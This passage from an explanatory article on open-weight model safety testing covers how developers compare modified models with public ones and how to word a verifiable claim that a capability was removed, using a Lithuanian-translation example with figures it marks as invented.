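A developer can combine the two approaches, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab did when they modified their models and then compared them with public ones. Tse and colleagues, from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, also recommend using both approaches. They would require the most intensive testing for models that exceed the best closed models and much less for models far behind them. This is a change for Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 was one of the nine model families without reported tests on modified versions.

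If a model is dangerous but no more so than others already available, a fixed limit on capability would prevent its release, while a comparison with those other models would allow it. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes close to this case. AISI found it strong at hacking without modification, but a rival open-weight model had scored higher on Moonshot's own test.

### How to word a claim that a model cannot do something

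Suppose a developer has tried to remove a model's ability to translate into Lithuanian. "This model cannot translate into Lithuanian" promises more than any test can show. A claim that others could check might read as follows, with invented figures:

Neither the 16-bit file nor the Q4_K_M file (hashes attached) produced an acceptable Lithuanian translation of any of 300 everyday English sentences. Both did no better than guessing when asked to choose the right translation from four, or to confirm or reject a given one. After fine-tuning on 10 million tokens of Lithuanian text and translations, the 16-bit model translated 31% of the sentences acceptably in the best run, across LoRA and full fine-tuning at five learning rates with three random seeds each. A control model of the same size and design, trained from the start without Lithuanian, reached 30% after the same fine-tuning. The two models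 also scored about the same after 100,000 and 1 million tokens.

The multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions would reveal a model that recognizes a correct translation but doesn't write one, as happened with the capital cities in Proud and Fram's experiments. Testing the 4-bit file would show whether rounding had brought the skill back. Readers can see from the training budget how much effort the claim covers.

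A control score of only 5% would have meant that the first model had probably kept much of its Lithuanian. The scores at smaller budgets matter because a model that still held the skill might relearn it faster than the control but end up with the same score. A developer who can't afford a control model can still report the 31%, but that score alone doesn't show that the skill is gone from the weights.

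The statement doesn't cover pruned versions, prompts that include a dictionary, or longer training. If someone later reached 80% with 100 million tokens, the statement would still be true, but the one-sentence version would have misled anyone who relied on it.
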